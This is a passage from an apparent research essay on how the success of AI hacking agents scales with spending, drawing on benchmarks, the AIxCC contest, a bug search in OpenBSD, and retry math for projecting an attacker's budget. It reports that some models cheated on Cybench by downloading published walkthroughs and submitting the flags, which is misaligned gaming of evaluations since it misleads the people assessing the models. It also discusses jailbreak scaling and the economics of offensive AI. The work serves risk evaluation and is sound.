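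The comparison between models is more persuasive. Opus 4.8 had the highest score, 93.9%, with 603 tool calls, while v4 Flash made more than 4,400 calls in each of its runs and scored about 20 points lower. Still, spending more sometimes helped, as when GPT-5.5 gained 6.9 points of its 81.0% score after passing $0.80.

### A public benchmark with little left to solve

Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* reports that the best unassisted model solved 17.5% of Cybench when it appeared in 2024. The strongest models are now so close to 100% that it is hard to see the value of extra spending on this benchmark. GPT-5.5 had solved 91.5% by $0.80, so a higher cap could add at most 8.5 points. It gained 2.6 points, or 31% of what remained. Opus 4.8 and v4 Flash gained far more points, but their gains were 42% and 43% of what they had left to solve. Much of the apparent difference in how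 well the three models use money comes from how few challenges GPT-5.5 had left.

Published solutions are a more serious problem, because contestants have posted explanations of many Cybench challenges online. *CTFusion* (2026) distinguishes between a model looking up a solution during the test and having memorised one in training. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found transcripts in which OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough and submitted the flag from it. It also found that it had left one solution in a file the agents could read. CAISI puts successful cheating at 0.3% or more of its Cybench logs, most of which came from models released before late 2025. The problem looks larger in *Every Model Cheats* (2026), which tested newer models on 23 of the challenges. On five of those challenges, every success under the baseline prompt came from cheating.

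Either kind of help distorts a cost curve more than a success rate. An agent that already has the solution skips the search for the flaw, which is usually the expensive part, so it succeeds after spending very little. This raises the left-hand end of the curve and lowers the cost per solve. Late successes are less likely to come from memorised solutions, although an agent may also search the internet only after its own ideas have failed. The finding that Opus 4.8 and v4 Flash solve more when they can spend beyond $0.80 is therefore more trustworthy than the costs per solve, which could be far too low for a target that nobody has written about.

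## What engineered bug-finding systems spend

Evaluators keep spending caps low partly because they test many models on many tasks. A team that builds one system for one purpose can spend far more, and the fullest public record of such spending comes from the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC). DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran this contest for systems that find and fix flaws in open-source software without human help, and announced the results of the final in August 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses the final using the organisers' data. Seven teams' systems worked on 53 challenges over about 143 hours, and each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. That budget comes to about $2,500 per challenge, compared with $2.10 per attempt in the Cybench study.

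### How the systems work

Most of the systems build on fuzzing, a software testing method that predates language models. A fuzzer runs a program on millions of altered inputs, keeps the ones that reach new parts of the code, and records any crash. Fuzzing is cheap and requires no understanding of the program. But random changes rarely produce a valid PDF or a correctly compressed message, so the fuzzer may never get past the code that rejects bad input.

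A language model can read that code and write a short script that produces valid inputs for the fuzzer to alter. Five teams also used agents to build crash-causing inputs directly, usually from a model's list of suspected flaws. When an agent's input failed to cause a crash, the system passed it to the fuzzer, which could sometimes alter it into one that did.

Once an input crashed the program, a model wrote a patch. The system then rebuilt the program, checked that the input no longer crashed it, and usually ran the project's own tests. Team Atlanta, which won the contest, argues that combining many approaches works only if something can judge the results automatically.

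The systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). DARPA first said that it had planted 70, but a correction to its *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) lowers the total to 63. The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially counted 18, with 11 patches, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with 12 patched.

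### What the $152 average covers

DARPA reported an average cost of about $152 per competition task. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* gave this as the cost of finding and patching one vulnerability, but it covers much less than that. The results slides by DARPA's programme manager, Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, define it as the cost of one "task success". A success could be any of four things:

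- an input that proves a flaw exists
- a patch
- a correct verdict on a report from another tool
- a bundle linking these items for the same flaw

The slides list total spending of $359,000, so an average of $152 per success implies about 2,360 successes. But the submission counts and accuracy rates in Zhang and colleagues' study imply only about 430 correct submissions once duplicates are removed. DARPA doesn't explain the difference, but repeated proofs of the same flaw could account for much of it. One team's system crashed, and its only output was more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

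The table divides the same $359,000 by different counts of success.

| What counts as a success | Number | Spending per success |
|---|---|---|
| Task success, as DARPA counted it | about 2,360 | $152 |
| Correct submission, without duplicates | about 430 | about $830 |
| Flaw proved, counted separately for each team | 203 | about $1,800 |
| Correct patch, counted separately for each team | 99 | about $3,600 |
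| Planted flaw found by at least one team | 54 | about $6,600 |
| Planted flaw patched by at least one team | 43 | about $8,300 |

Each figure covers all four kinds of work, so none is the price of a single task. The last two rows are high because seven teams searched the same software, whereas an attacker would pay for only one search. The third row is closest to what one team spent per flaw it proved, and it is about twelve times the published average.

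### What each team spent

No team used its whole allowance, and together the teams spent 38% of the money available. Zhang and colleagues' spending figures almost match those published by the winning team in its technical report, *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), and by the runner-up, Trail of Bits (2025).

| Team | Computing | Models | Total | Flaws proved | Correct patches | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
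| Team Atlanta | $73,900 | $29,400 | $103,300 | 43 | 31 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | $18,500 | $21,100 | $39,600 | 28 | 19 | 219.4 |
| Theori | $20,300 | $11,500 | $31,800 | 34 | 20 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | $63,200 | $12,200 | $75,400 | 28 | 14 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | $54,900 | $2,900 | $57,800 | 28 | 11 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $38,700 | $1,100 | $39,800 | 41 | 3 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | $7,100 | $600 | $7,800 | 1 | 1 | 9.6 |

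More than three quarters of the money went to computing, so a curve plotted against tokens would leave out most of the cost. 42-b3yond-6ug relied mainly on conventional fuzzing and proved 41 flaws with $1,100 of model use. Fuzzing Brain spent eleven times as much on models and proved 28. According to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), which drew on interviews with the teams, Fuzzing Brain got about 90% of its proofs directly from models.

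The planted flaws partly explain why fuzzing did so well. Zhang and colleagues later ran ordinary fuzzers on the challenges and found 34 of the 63 without any language model. They had an advantage over the teams, because they ran the fuzzers only on the parts of each program known to contain a flaw.

The seven totals don't form a success-versus-spend curve. Each comes from a different system, and some teams spent little because their systems broke down. Trail of Bits and Theori scored well early, then almost stopped scoring, probably after a very large challenge filled their disks. Their low cost per point may partly result from those failures. A graph of one team's score over time wouldn't give the curve either, because new challenges kept arriving and the score could rise without more spending on the old ones.

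The costs may also be higher than a patient attacker would pay. Theori (2025) explains that early submissions earned more points and spending didn't affect the score, so it ran three models at once on each suspected flaw and stopped the other two when one succeeded.

### How engineering shifts the curve

Trail of Bits and 42-b3yond-6ug spent almost the same amount, but Trail of Bits scored more than twice as many points because 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points to a software bug in its submission process. 42-b3yond-6ug proved many more flaws than Trail of Bits. The ranking of two systems with similar spending can therefore depend on which task the evaluator counts and on faults unrelated to the models' skill.

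Such faults were common. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences in score to how reliably the systems ran, and estimate that a system applying basic methods reliably would have finished in the top three. The winner, Team Atlanta, was lucky to discover, hours before the deadline, that its system skipped patching for any file with "fuzz" in its path and that the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in every project's name.

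Engineering can also make the same money go further. Theori's system produced up to tens of thousands of suspected flaws, nearly all of them false alarms. Investigating each one with an agent cost about $0.50, so 10,000 would have cost $5,000. Theori first had a model score every suspected flaw for about $0.001 each, then sent only the top fifth to the agent, which reduces the total for 10,000 to about $1,010.

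If an improvement makes every dollar do the work of *k* dollars, the new curve is

*S*ₙₑw*(t)* = *S(kt)*,

where *S* is the old curve. Plotted against the logarithm of spending, the whole curve moves left by log *k* and its plateau stays at the same height. For the filtering stage alone, *k* is about 5. But the filter also discards four fifths of the reports without a closer look, and any real flaws among them are lost unless another part of the system finds them. It could therefore lower the plateau even as it makes early successes cheaper.

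Other engineering raises the plateau. Six of the systems each found 7 to 16 planted flaws that Zhang and colleagues' fuzzers had missed, and the researchers credit these finds mainly to the language models. No one has measured how much each technique contributed, because that would require running the competing designs with the same models and budgets. The contest shows that design matters a great deal at a given level of spending, but it doesn't give a value of *k* that an evaluator could apply to another agent.

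### A thousand runs on OpenBSD

The contest made searching for bugs easier than it would be in real software. The organisers supplied the test programs that fuzzers need, and in two thirds of the scored challenges they told the systems which recent code change to examine. The lead developer of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, wrote in *AIxCC curl details* (2025) that the flaws planted in curl were fairly straightforward, though he had not looked closely at the other projects.

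*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic researchers searched for existing flaws, rather than planted ones, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Their scaffold was much simpler than the contest systems. A model ranked the source files by how likely they were to contain a flaw, and the researchers assigned each agent a different file, starting with the likeliest. They told each agent little more than to find a security flaw. Another agent then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

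The search produced several dozen findings in a thousand runs, at a total cost of under $20,000. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

The price that applies depends on what the searcher wanted. If "several dozen" findings means between 36 and 60, a searcher who would accept any of them paid a few hundred dollars for each. A searcher who wanted only the most serious flaw paid up to $20,000 for all thousand runs. The $50 figure would apply only to a searcher who already knew which file to examine and was sure that one run would be enough.

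Even $20,000 is the cost of one search, not the expected cost per success. If a run on the right file finds the flaw half the time, so does a full pass over the files, and repeating full passes until one succeeds would cost about $40,000 on average. Anthropic has not published the success rate on that file, so the true average could be well above or below this.

This search also shows that a large budget can go to many short runs. The thousand runs cost less than $20 each on average, well below the $168 cost of the median successful run on AISI's Zero Energy range. A per-run cap of $50 would not have prevented the discovery, but an evaluator who made only ten runs would probably have missed it. A report on this kind of work needs to state the number of runs and the total spending as well as the cap.

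The contest and the OpenBSD search show that people can productively use budgets far above the usual caps. Trail of Bits' system processed about 13 billion tokens, or 250 million per challenge, two and a half times AISI's limit for a run on its ranges. But neither case shows whether the last few thousand dollars still added much. Anthropic could answer this for OpenBSD by plotting the number of distinct confirmed findings against cumulative spending. Because the search began with the most promising files, that curve would probably flatten, and an attacker could use the point where it flattened to decide when to move on to other software.

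### Finding, patching and exploiting

A flaw is useful to most attackers only once they can exploit it, which means using it to take control of a machine or steal data. Epoch AI treats finding and exploiting flaws as separate capabilities and notes that an attack needs both. Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 found flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced working exploits 181 times.

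Mythos Preview found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely, but even after several thousand scans it could not exploit any of them remotely. It did write exploits that require existing access to the machine. In one case it turned a published flaw into an exploit in half a day for under $1,000. The price of the OpenBSD search is therefore not a measure of the price of an attack.

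Zhang and colleagues also tested patching on its own. For each of the 63 planted flaws, they gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an input that triggered the flaw and up to three runs to fix it. It fixed 33 correctly for $119.53 in model costs, or $3.62 per correct fix. For another 20, it wrote patches that passed every automatic check but were wrong, and experts needed a week to identify them. At $60 an hour, that week would add about $73 to the cost of each correct fix. The winning system had a lower error rate, with about 16% of its counted patches incorrect, but its costs also included finding the flaws.

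### Costs and failures outside the totals

The contest figures leave out the cost of building the systems. According to Trail of Bits, each finalist received $2 million to improve its system over a year, so the seven together received 39 times what they spent in the final. Kim and colleagues report that each team also had $100,000 in computing and $150,000 in model credits for development.

How much this matters depends on reuse. If development costs *D*, each success costs a further *m*, and the system achieves *n* successes over its lifetime, the average cost is

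*D*/*n* + *m*.

With *D* at $2 million and *m* at the contest's $1,800 per flaw proved, development is the larger share of the spend until the system has proved about 1,100 flaws. But an attacker may not have to pay *D*, since DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open-source software. The attacker would still have to get one running, and Team Atlanta has tried to reduce that work by preparing a version for a single workstation.

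People also have to check what the systems find. Anthropic hired security professionals to validate reports before sending them to software maintainers, and Carlini and colleagues don't include that labour in the cost of the searches. An attacker can skip most of this work, because a false report wastes their own time but doesn't damage a maintainer's trust.

Successful searches are also more likely to be reported than failed ones. Carlini and colleagues chose particularly interesting examples and give no costs for searches that found nothing. If a laboratory ran ten searches at $20,000 each and described only the one that succeeded, the discovery would appear to have cost $20,000 when the laboratory had spent $200,000. The contest figures largely avoid this problem because they cover every finalist, including Lacrosse, which spent $7,800 and proved one flaw.

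## Projecting results to an attacker's budget

The OpenBSD search cost just under $20,000, and each contest team could spend $135,000. AISI stops its CTF runs at 50 million tokens, which would cost about $115 at the per-token price of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy. To find out what an agent could do with a criminal group's budget, an evaluator must either spend that much on testing or project the measured curve past its last point.

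Tommaso Cerruti called for projection in May 2026, in *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute*, an article on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. McFadyen and colleagues cite the article when they argue that curves matter most if an evaluation is meant to show what well-resourced actors could achieve. They add that the low end of a curve also matters because it shows what attackers with little money could do. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 conference talk, Noam Brown proposes that developers revise their preparedness frameworks to allow for realistic use of large budgets. These frameworks set out which abilities call for which safeguards.

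AISI said in July 2026 that it was developing methods to forecast high-budget results from lower-budget runs. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether the range of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing. Results from beyond that point would need little projection. On AISI's CTFs, however, all ten models were still improving at the budget cap.

An attacker with more money can pay for more runs or for longer ones. The mathematics of more runs is much better understood.

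### More runs at the same tasks

Let *pᵢ* be the chance that one run solves task *i*. The retry formula gives the chance of solving that task within *k* independent runs, and averaging over a suite of *m* tasks gives

*S(k)* = 1 − (1/*m*) Σ (1 − *pᵢ*)ᵏ.

Two suites with the same average success rate can have very different curves, because the power *k* applies to each task before averaging. The agent succeeds in 10% of its runs on each of the invented suites below.

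Real suites fall between the extremes in the first and last rows. The success chances in the middle rows follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1.

| Invented suite | 1 run per task | 10 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task in ten always solved, the rest never | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Very uneven (62% of tasks have less than a 1% chance) | 10% | 26% | 41% | 53% |
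| Less uneven (23% of tasks have less than a 1% chance) | 10% | 45% | 80% | 93% |
| Every task has a 10% chance | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An evaluator who publishes only the 10% has given readers no way to tell which row applies.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave a coding model up to 250 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Lite, a set of problems from real software projects. The model solved 15.9% of the tasks with one attempt and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved 97% within 20 attempts. Across several kinds of task, the share solved often rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, over four orders of magnitude.

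### Why power laws appear

Brown and colleagues also fitted a more exact curve, in which the negative logarithm of the success rate falls as a power of the number of attempts:

−log *S(k)* ≈ *ak*⁻ᵇ.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that this is odd, because on any single task the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, much faster than a power law. They confirmed the exponential pattern on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful requests that researchers had used in attempts to get past models' safeguards, known as jailbreaking.

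The explanation lies in the mix of tasks. After *k* attempts, the agent has almost certainly solved any task whose chance per attempt is well above 1/*k*, and has almost certainly not solved one whose chance is far below it. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of tasks with a chance below 1/*k*. If the density of tasks near zero follows *Cp*ᵇ⁻¹, that share is about

∫ *Cp*ᵇ⁻¹ d*p* = (*C*/*b*) *k*⁻ᵇ, with the integral from 0 to 1/*k*.

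This is a power law with exponent *b*. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a power law appears only if the tasks have this kind of distribution near zero. For one model they examined, Llama 3 8B Instruct, attackers got every request past the safeguards within the attempts allowed. There was therefore no tail of very hard requests, and the attackers' success rate rose faster than a power law.

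The exponent therefore depends on both the model and the task suite. On a hacking benchmark, it depends partly on how many nearly impossible challenges the designers included, and an attacker's real targets may be a different mix. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) projects risks from small tests to the scale of a public release, and it similarly assumes that past queries represent future ones. It suggests updating forecasts with evidence from real use. Evaluators of hacking agents can seldom do this, because attackers don't report their failures.

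### Fitting the curve from a few runs

The common way to project a power law is to plot the measured points on logarithmic axes and extend the best-fitting straight line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, find several faults in this method. The points all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The line can also predict success rates above 100%.

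A small sample may also show the wrong power law. Suppose the failure rate after *k* attempts is 0.8/*k* + 0.1/*k*⁰·¹. The first term comes from easy tasks and the second from hard ones. Failures fall from 90% after one attempt to 16% after ten. A power law through those two points predicts 0.5% after a thousand attempts, but the true figure is 5.1%, ten times as high. By then almost all the remaining failures are on the hard tasks, which had little influence on the early points.

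Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a beta distribution to the number of successes and attempts on each task, then calculate *S(k)* from it. They tested this on math problems, programming problems and harmful requests, with 10,000 recorded attempts at each. They used between one and a hundred attempts per problem to predict success for up to a thousand attempts, then compared the predictions with the full record. Their method came closest across the models and datasets. An earlier method that Schaeffer and colleagues had used to estimate the exponent did better than the straight line but consistently underestimated success at large *k*. The two teams share members, so the newer work is largely a correction of the group's own method. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) applies the same kind of fit to jailbreaking.

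Kazdan and colleagues also recommend making more attempts at the tasks with the fewest successes. Knowing whether an agent has a 25% or a 75% chance of solving a task on each attempt hardly affects a forecast for a thousand attempts, since the agent will solve it either way. In simulations with a few very hard tasks among many easy ones, allocating attempts this way produced much better forecasts, but its benefit was hard to isolate on the real data.

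Most hacking evaluations give every task the same small number of runs. After five failures and no successes on a task, the true success rate could still be as high as 45%, compared with 6% after fifty. Evaluators could therefore learn more about what a patient attacker could do by moving runs from the easy CTFs to the unsolved ones.

The method applies only when each attempt starts afresh with the same chance of success. Kazdan and colleagues exclude attempts that learn from earlier ones, such as code repair guided by error messages. An agent can learn within a run, as long as the next run starts afresh. So the method can project from five runs of 50 million tokens to five hundred such runs, but not to a single run of 5 billion tokens.

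### Longer runs: five projections from two results

Theory is less helpful for longer runs. AISI's link between token use and human working time suggests why success rises with the logarithm of tokens, but it doesn't determine the curve's shape far beyond the data. An invented example shows how much a projection depends on that shape. An agent solves 10% of a suite within 1 million tokens per run and 20% within 10 million. The curves in the table all pass exactly through both results.

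| Assumed pattern for each tenfold increase | At 100M tokens | At 1B tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Success gains 10 points (a straight line in log tokens) | 30% | 40% |
| The failure rate falls to 8/9 of its previous value (a power law in failures) | 29% | 37% |
| The negative log of success falls to 0.70 of its previous value (the power law of Brown and colleagues) | 32% | 46% |
| The odds of success rise by a factor of 2.25 (a logistic curve) | 36% | 56% |
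| Each gain is a sixth of the one before (a plateau) | 22% | 22% |

The two power laws are easy to confuse. They nearly coincide when failures are rare, because −log(1 − *f*) is close to *f* when *f* is small, but at these low success rates they differ by nine percentage points.

Choosing a curve also means assuming something about very large budgets. The straight line eventually passes 100%. The power laws and the logistic curve approach 100% but never pass it, which means that enough tokens would solve every task. Only the plateau allows for tasks that the agent can't solve however large the budget.

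Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. If the two results came from 355 independent runs, the number in AISI's CTF data for each model, the straight-line projection of 40% would have a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 50%. That interval assumes the straight line is correct, but the projection ranges from 22% to 56% depending on the curve chosen. Reporting only the sampling error therefore leaves out the larger part of the uncertainty.

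### Testing a projection on budgets already measured

The evaluator could narrow the choice by letting all 355 runs continue to 100 million tokens. The plateau predicts about 6 new successes by then, the power law in failures 32, the straight line 36, the power law of Brown and colleagues 44 and the logistic curve 57. A count near 35 would rule out the plateau and the logistic curve. It wouldn't distinguish between the other three, but they differ by only nine points at 1 billion tokens.

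The evaluator can run a similar test without any new runs, by hiding part of the log. For runs capped at 50 million tokens, the procedure would be:

1. Choose a cutoff, such as 500,000 tokens, and treat every run as if it had stopped there.
2. Fit each candidate curve to what had happened by the cutoff.
3. Predict the success rate at 50 million tokens.
4. Compare the prediction with the real result, and record the size and direction of the error.
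5. Repeat with other cutoffs and other models.

With a cutoff of 500,000 tokens, the method has to predict results at up to 100 times that budget. Its error roughly indicates how far to trust a projection from 50 million tokens to 5 billion. A test that hides only the range from 25 to 50 million tokens would support projecting to at most double the budget. AISI's logs for ten models on 71 CTFs would be enough to try this, and publishing the errors would help answer its open question about low-budget and high-budget runs.

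The fit should use the spending at each run's first success and treat runs that hadn't succeeded by the cutoff as censored. Fitting a line to points along the curve would repeat the mistake that Kazdan and colleagues criticise. The evaluator should also fit the method to older models and test it on newer ones. Newer models gain more from each tenfold increase in spending, so a rule that fits models from 2025 may underestimate their successors.

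Even a projection method that predicts hidden data well can miss a change that happens only beyond the largest budget tested. For example, AISI reports that no model completed The Last Ones range with fewer than 30 million tokens. Anyone projecting the completion rate from runs of up to 25 million tokens would have predicted zero at 100 million, where Mythos Preview completed three runs in ten.

Projecting the number of steps completed avoids the zeros, but it can also mislead. McFadyen and colleagues found that the oldest and newest of five models both levelled off on this range, probably for opposite reasons. The oldest seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while the newest had already completed most of the steps. A projection should therefore account for how much of the task remains, as well as the slope.

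AISI says that the latest models reached even higher CTF scores with budgets above 100 million tokens. This is some evidence against a plateau soon after 50 million, but without the scores nobody can use it to choose among the rising curves.

### What attackers can spend

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts cyber operations into five categories by the resources behind them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions with their spending limits. The last column below is a rough conversion of those limits into runs, assuming that each run costs $115 and the attacker spends the whole budget on runs.

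| Category | People and time | Budget for one operation | Runs of 50M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | up to $1,000 | about 9 |
| Professional opportunistic efforts | One capable person, several weeks | up to $10,000 | about 90 |
| Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months | up to $1 million | about 9,000 |
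| Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, a year | up to $10 million | about 90,000 |
| Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years | up to $1 billion | about 9 million |

The first two categories need little or no projection, because a laboratory can afford nine runs at a task and ninety at a few important ones. The third category is about a hundred times larger than that, so projection becomes unavoidable somewhere between the second and third categories. The 10- to 50-fold increase in tokens that AISI and Irregular found useful is large for an evaluation but small on this scale.

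The conversion probably overstates what the larger groups would spend on tokens. A budget of $10 million for 100 people for a year comes to $100,000 per person, about one salary. The definitions don't separate wages from other costs, so a group that kept all its staff might have little left for an agent. But a group that replaced half its staff with agents could spend millions on tokens. RAND drew up the categories to help AI companies protect their models from theft, before agents could do much of this work, and describes them as thresholds along a continuum.

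State budgets are harder still to interpret. RAND warns that a state that already has the tools and infrastructure can reuse them many times, so the cost of one more attack is much lower than the total. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that the leading states can each run more than 100 of the $10 million operations a year. A state that built a good agent could use it in all of them.

For the weakest attackers, the more pressing finding is that they need to spend very little. RAND had earlier watched people try a set of CTFs with chatbots from August 2025. Almost everyone, including people with some security training, failed the harder challenges even with eight hours. In June 2026, RAND reported giving the same challenges to Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agents solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 across the whole set. The researchers used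 prompts that contained no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process hung. An amateur with $1,000 could pay for that set of attacks fifty times, so projecting the results to that budget would add nothing.

At the other end, researchers are already willing to pay for a single run of 1 billion tokens. AISI points to MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. A recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on it and made progress that earlier models could not, on work that would take a human engineer weeks. At the Zero Energy price, 1 billion tokens would cost about $2,300.

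### What a target is worth

An attacker who can spend $1 million won't necessarily do so. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about jailbreaking. A success rate after a fixed number of queries doesn't account for differences in the effort attacks take, or show whether the prize is worth that effort. The paper proposes measuring attacks by the total computation they use.

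For hacking, the retry mathematics can turn the value of a target into a budget. Suppose a successful break-in is worth *V* and each run costs *c*. The attacker doesn't know how hard the target is, but believes that targets in general resemble the very uneven suite in the first table. Before the first run, the estimated chance of success is 10%. Every failure makes it more likely that the target is one of the hard ones, and after *n* failures the estimate for the next run is

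0.1/(1 + *n*).

The attacker should stop when *V* times this chance falls below *c*. By then, the attacker has spent close to *V*/10. If the prize is $100,000 and each run costs $115, the attacker gives up after 86 failures, having spent about $9,900. A syndicate with a $1 million budget would stop at the same point, unless it had another reason to want this target.

The fraction of one tenth comes from the invented suite and would differ for real targets. But the calculation suggests that evaluators should base the projected budget on both the attacker's resources and the target's value. For ordinary companies, the target's value may often be the lower limit. When a state wants a particular secret, market prices may not reflect how much it values that secret, so the state's resources are the better guide.

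### Why a projection can be too low

The same dollar budget buys more each year. Even at Cottier's slowest estimate, a ninefold annual fall in costs, the straight-line projection would rise by 9.5 points in a year with no increase in spending. A projection to an attacker's budget therefore applies only to a particular date.

The attacker may also use a better scaffold than the evaluator did, or spend part of the money on improving the agent before attacking. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) argues that risk assessments should therefore cover more of the options open to adversaries. Princeton CITP's *The “Bubble” of Risk* describes the same research and calls the space of improvements open to an adversary a "bubble". The bubble grows if a developer lets customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) or query it repeatedly. The adversary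 in the study spent only about $36, which paid for eight hours on an H100, a specialised AI chip.

So small a sum changes the best use of almost any budget. Suppose the attacker has *B* dollars and spends *I* of them on improvements, after which every remaining dollar does the work of *m*. The improvement pays for itself if

*m*(*B* − *I*) > *B*.

If improvements cost $36, *m* needs to be only 1.04 with a $1,000 budget, but about 3.6 with a $50 budget. Attackers with larger budgets thus have more reason to improve the agent first, and these are the attackers whose results evaluators try to project. A curve measured with one fixed agent leaves out the option of improving the agent, however carefully the evaluator extends it. Evaluators could include this option by spending part of the test budget on improving the agent and counting that money on the horizontal axis.

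A run against a real target can also build on earlier runs. In RAND's tests, one model exploited progress that a different model had already made on the target system, which saved time and money. The formula for independent runs assumes that each run starts from a clean system, so an attacker who reuses a stolen password or an open back door from an earlier run will do better than the formula predicts.

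### Why a projection can be too high

The risk that a failed run closes the route also limits how much an attacker can usefully spend. If that risk is 2% per run, an attacker who never succeeds gets 50 runs on average before the route closes, for about $5,750. Against that target, a syndicate with $1 million has hardly any advantage over a professional with $10,000. Some systems impose a stricter limit, such as locking an account after a few wrong passwords. The horizontal axis should stop at the attacker's budget or the amount the attacker can spend before the route closes, whichever is smaller.

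The repeated-attempt formula also counts a task as solved if any run solves it, so it assumes the attacker can recognise the successful run. Brown and colleagues found that extra attempts directly improve performance where a computer can check the answers, as in programming and formal proofs. The same is true of many exploits, but the projection is less reliable for work such as deciding which of a thousand stolen documents matters. In a small pilot, McFadyen and colleagues report, a language model choosing among an agent's own answers could recover much of the performance lost on some benchmarks when the correct answer can't be identified, so the problem may shrink as models get better at judging work.

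Tasks that the agent can never solve are the biggest mathematical problem. A beta distribution has no group of tasks with zero chance of success, so the fitted curve always climbs towards 100%. If 30% of the tasks are impossible for the agent, the true curve stops at 70%. A few runs per task can't show which curve is right, and even with 10,000 attempts per problem, Kazdan and colleagues could not measure success rates below one in 10,000. A syndicate that could pay for 9,000 runs per task would solve most of the tasks that have a one in 1,000 chance of success on each run, but five runs per task give no useful information about how common those tasks are.

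An evaluator can at least show how much the projection depends on whether some tasks are impossible by fitting the data twice, once with a beta distribution alone and once with an added share of impossible tasks. If the two fits give similar success rates at the attacker's budget, the evaluator doesn't need to settle the question. If the rates differ widely, the projection depends mainly on an assumption about tasks that no run has solved.

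A straight line fitted to the early part of a longer run will also project too high if the gains later slow down, as they did for the agents that Liu and colleagues tested. The evaluator should therefore project the results of one long run and of several shorter runs with the same total cost, and report the better result.

### What to publish with a projection

Readers can judge a projected figure only if the evaluator also gives:

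- the number of runs at each task, the number of successes, and the spending at each success
- the ratio between the projected budget and the largest one tested
- whether the extra money pays for longer runs, more runs or a better agent
- the results from every curve that fits the measured data about equally well
- the method's error on hidden budgets, for an increase of the same size
- the share of tasks that no run solved, and how the method treats them
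- the date, the token prices, and any wages or tools included in the budget
- the assumptions about defenders, the number of attempts allowed, and how the attacker recognises success

A fair report on the invented agent would state that the agent solved 20% of the tasks within 10 million tokens per run, across 355 runs. It would project a success rate of 22% to 56% for a single run on an undefended target with 1 billion tokens, a hundred times the largest budget tested. It would add that no one had checked the method over so large an increase. A developer deciding whether to release the model would have to plan for the upper end of that range or pay for runs at 100 million tokens to narrow it.

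## What it costs to measure a whole curve

Long runs cost less than one might expect from their token caps. In the March 2026 tests, AISI paid about $10 on average for a run of up to 50 million tokens, with a maximum below $60. Irregular's 1,000-turn runs averaged under $1 on the easier challenges and up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, but approached $100 on a few of the hardest.

Any AISI run that used its whole allowance therefore cost less than $1.20 per million tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy cost nearly twice that, so repeating the March tests with a newer model could cost more.

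### The bill for one suite

Most of the expense comes from the number of runs. McFadyen and colleagues used five runs for each of AISI's 71 CTFs, which would cost $3,550 per model at $10 a run and still only $21,300 at $60. The total grows quickly when an evaluator adds models, scaffolds or repeats.

| Design, with 71 tasks | Runs | Cost at $10 per run |
|---|---|---|
| One model, 5 runs per task | 355 | $3,550 |
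| Ten models, 5 runs per task | 3,550 | $35,500 |
| Ten models, three scaffolds, 5 runs per task | 10,650 | $106,500 |
| Ten models, three scaffolds, 50 runs per task | 106,500 | $1,065,000 |

The last row is the price of looking for rare successes on every task, including the many where five runs would have been enough.

If the agent is told its budget, each cap needs a separate run, and the results can't all be read from one log. Three failed runs, capped at 2.5, 10 and 50 million tokens, use 62.5 million tokens in total, only 25% more than the longest run alone.

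Raising the highest cap is much more expensive. The table applies AISI's example trend, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling, to 355 runs at $1.20 per million tokens. It assumes every unsuccessful run continues to the cap, so these runs cost more on average than AISI's.

| Change in cap | Change in success rate | Added cost | Cost per added success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25M to 50M | 24.6% to 30.0% | $7,700 | $400 |
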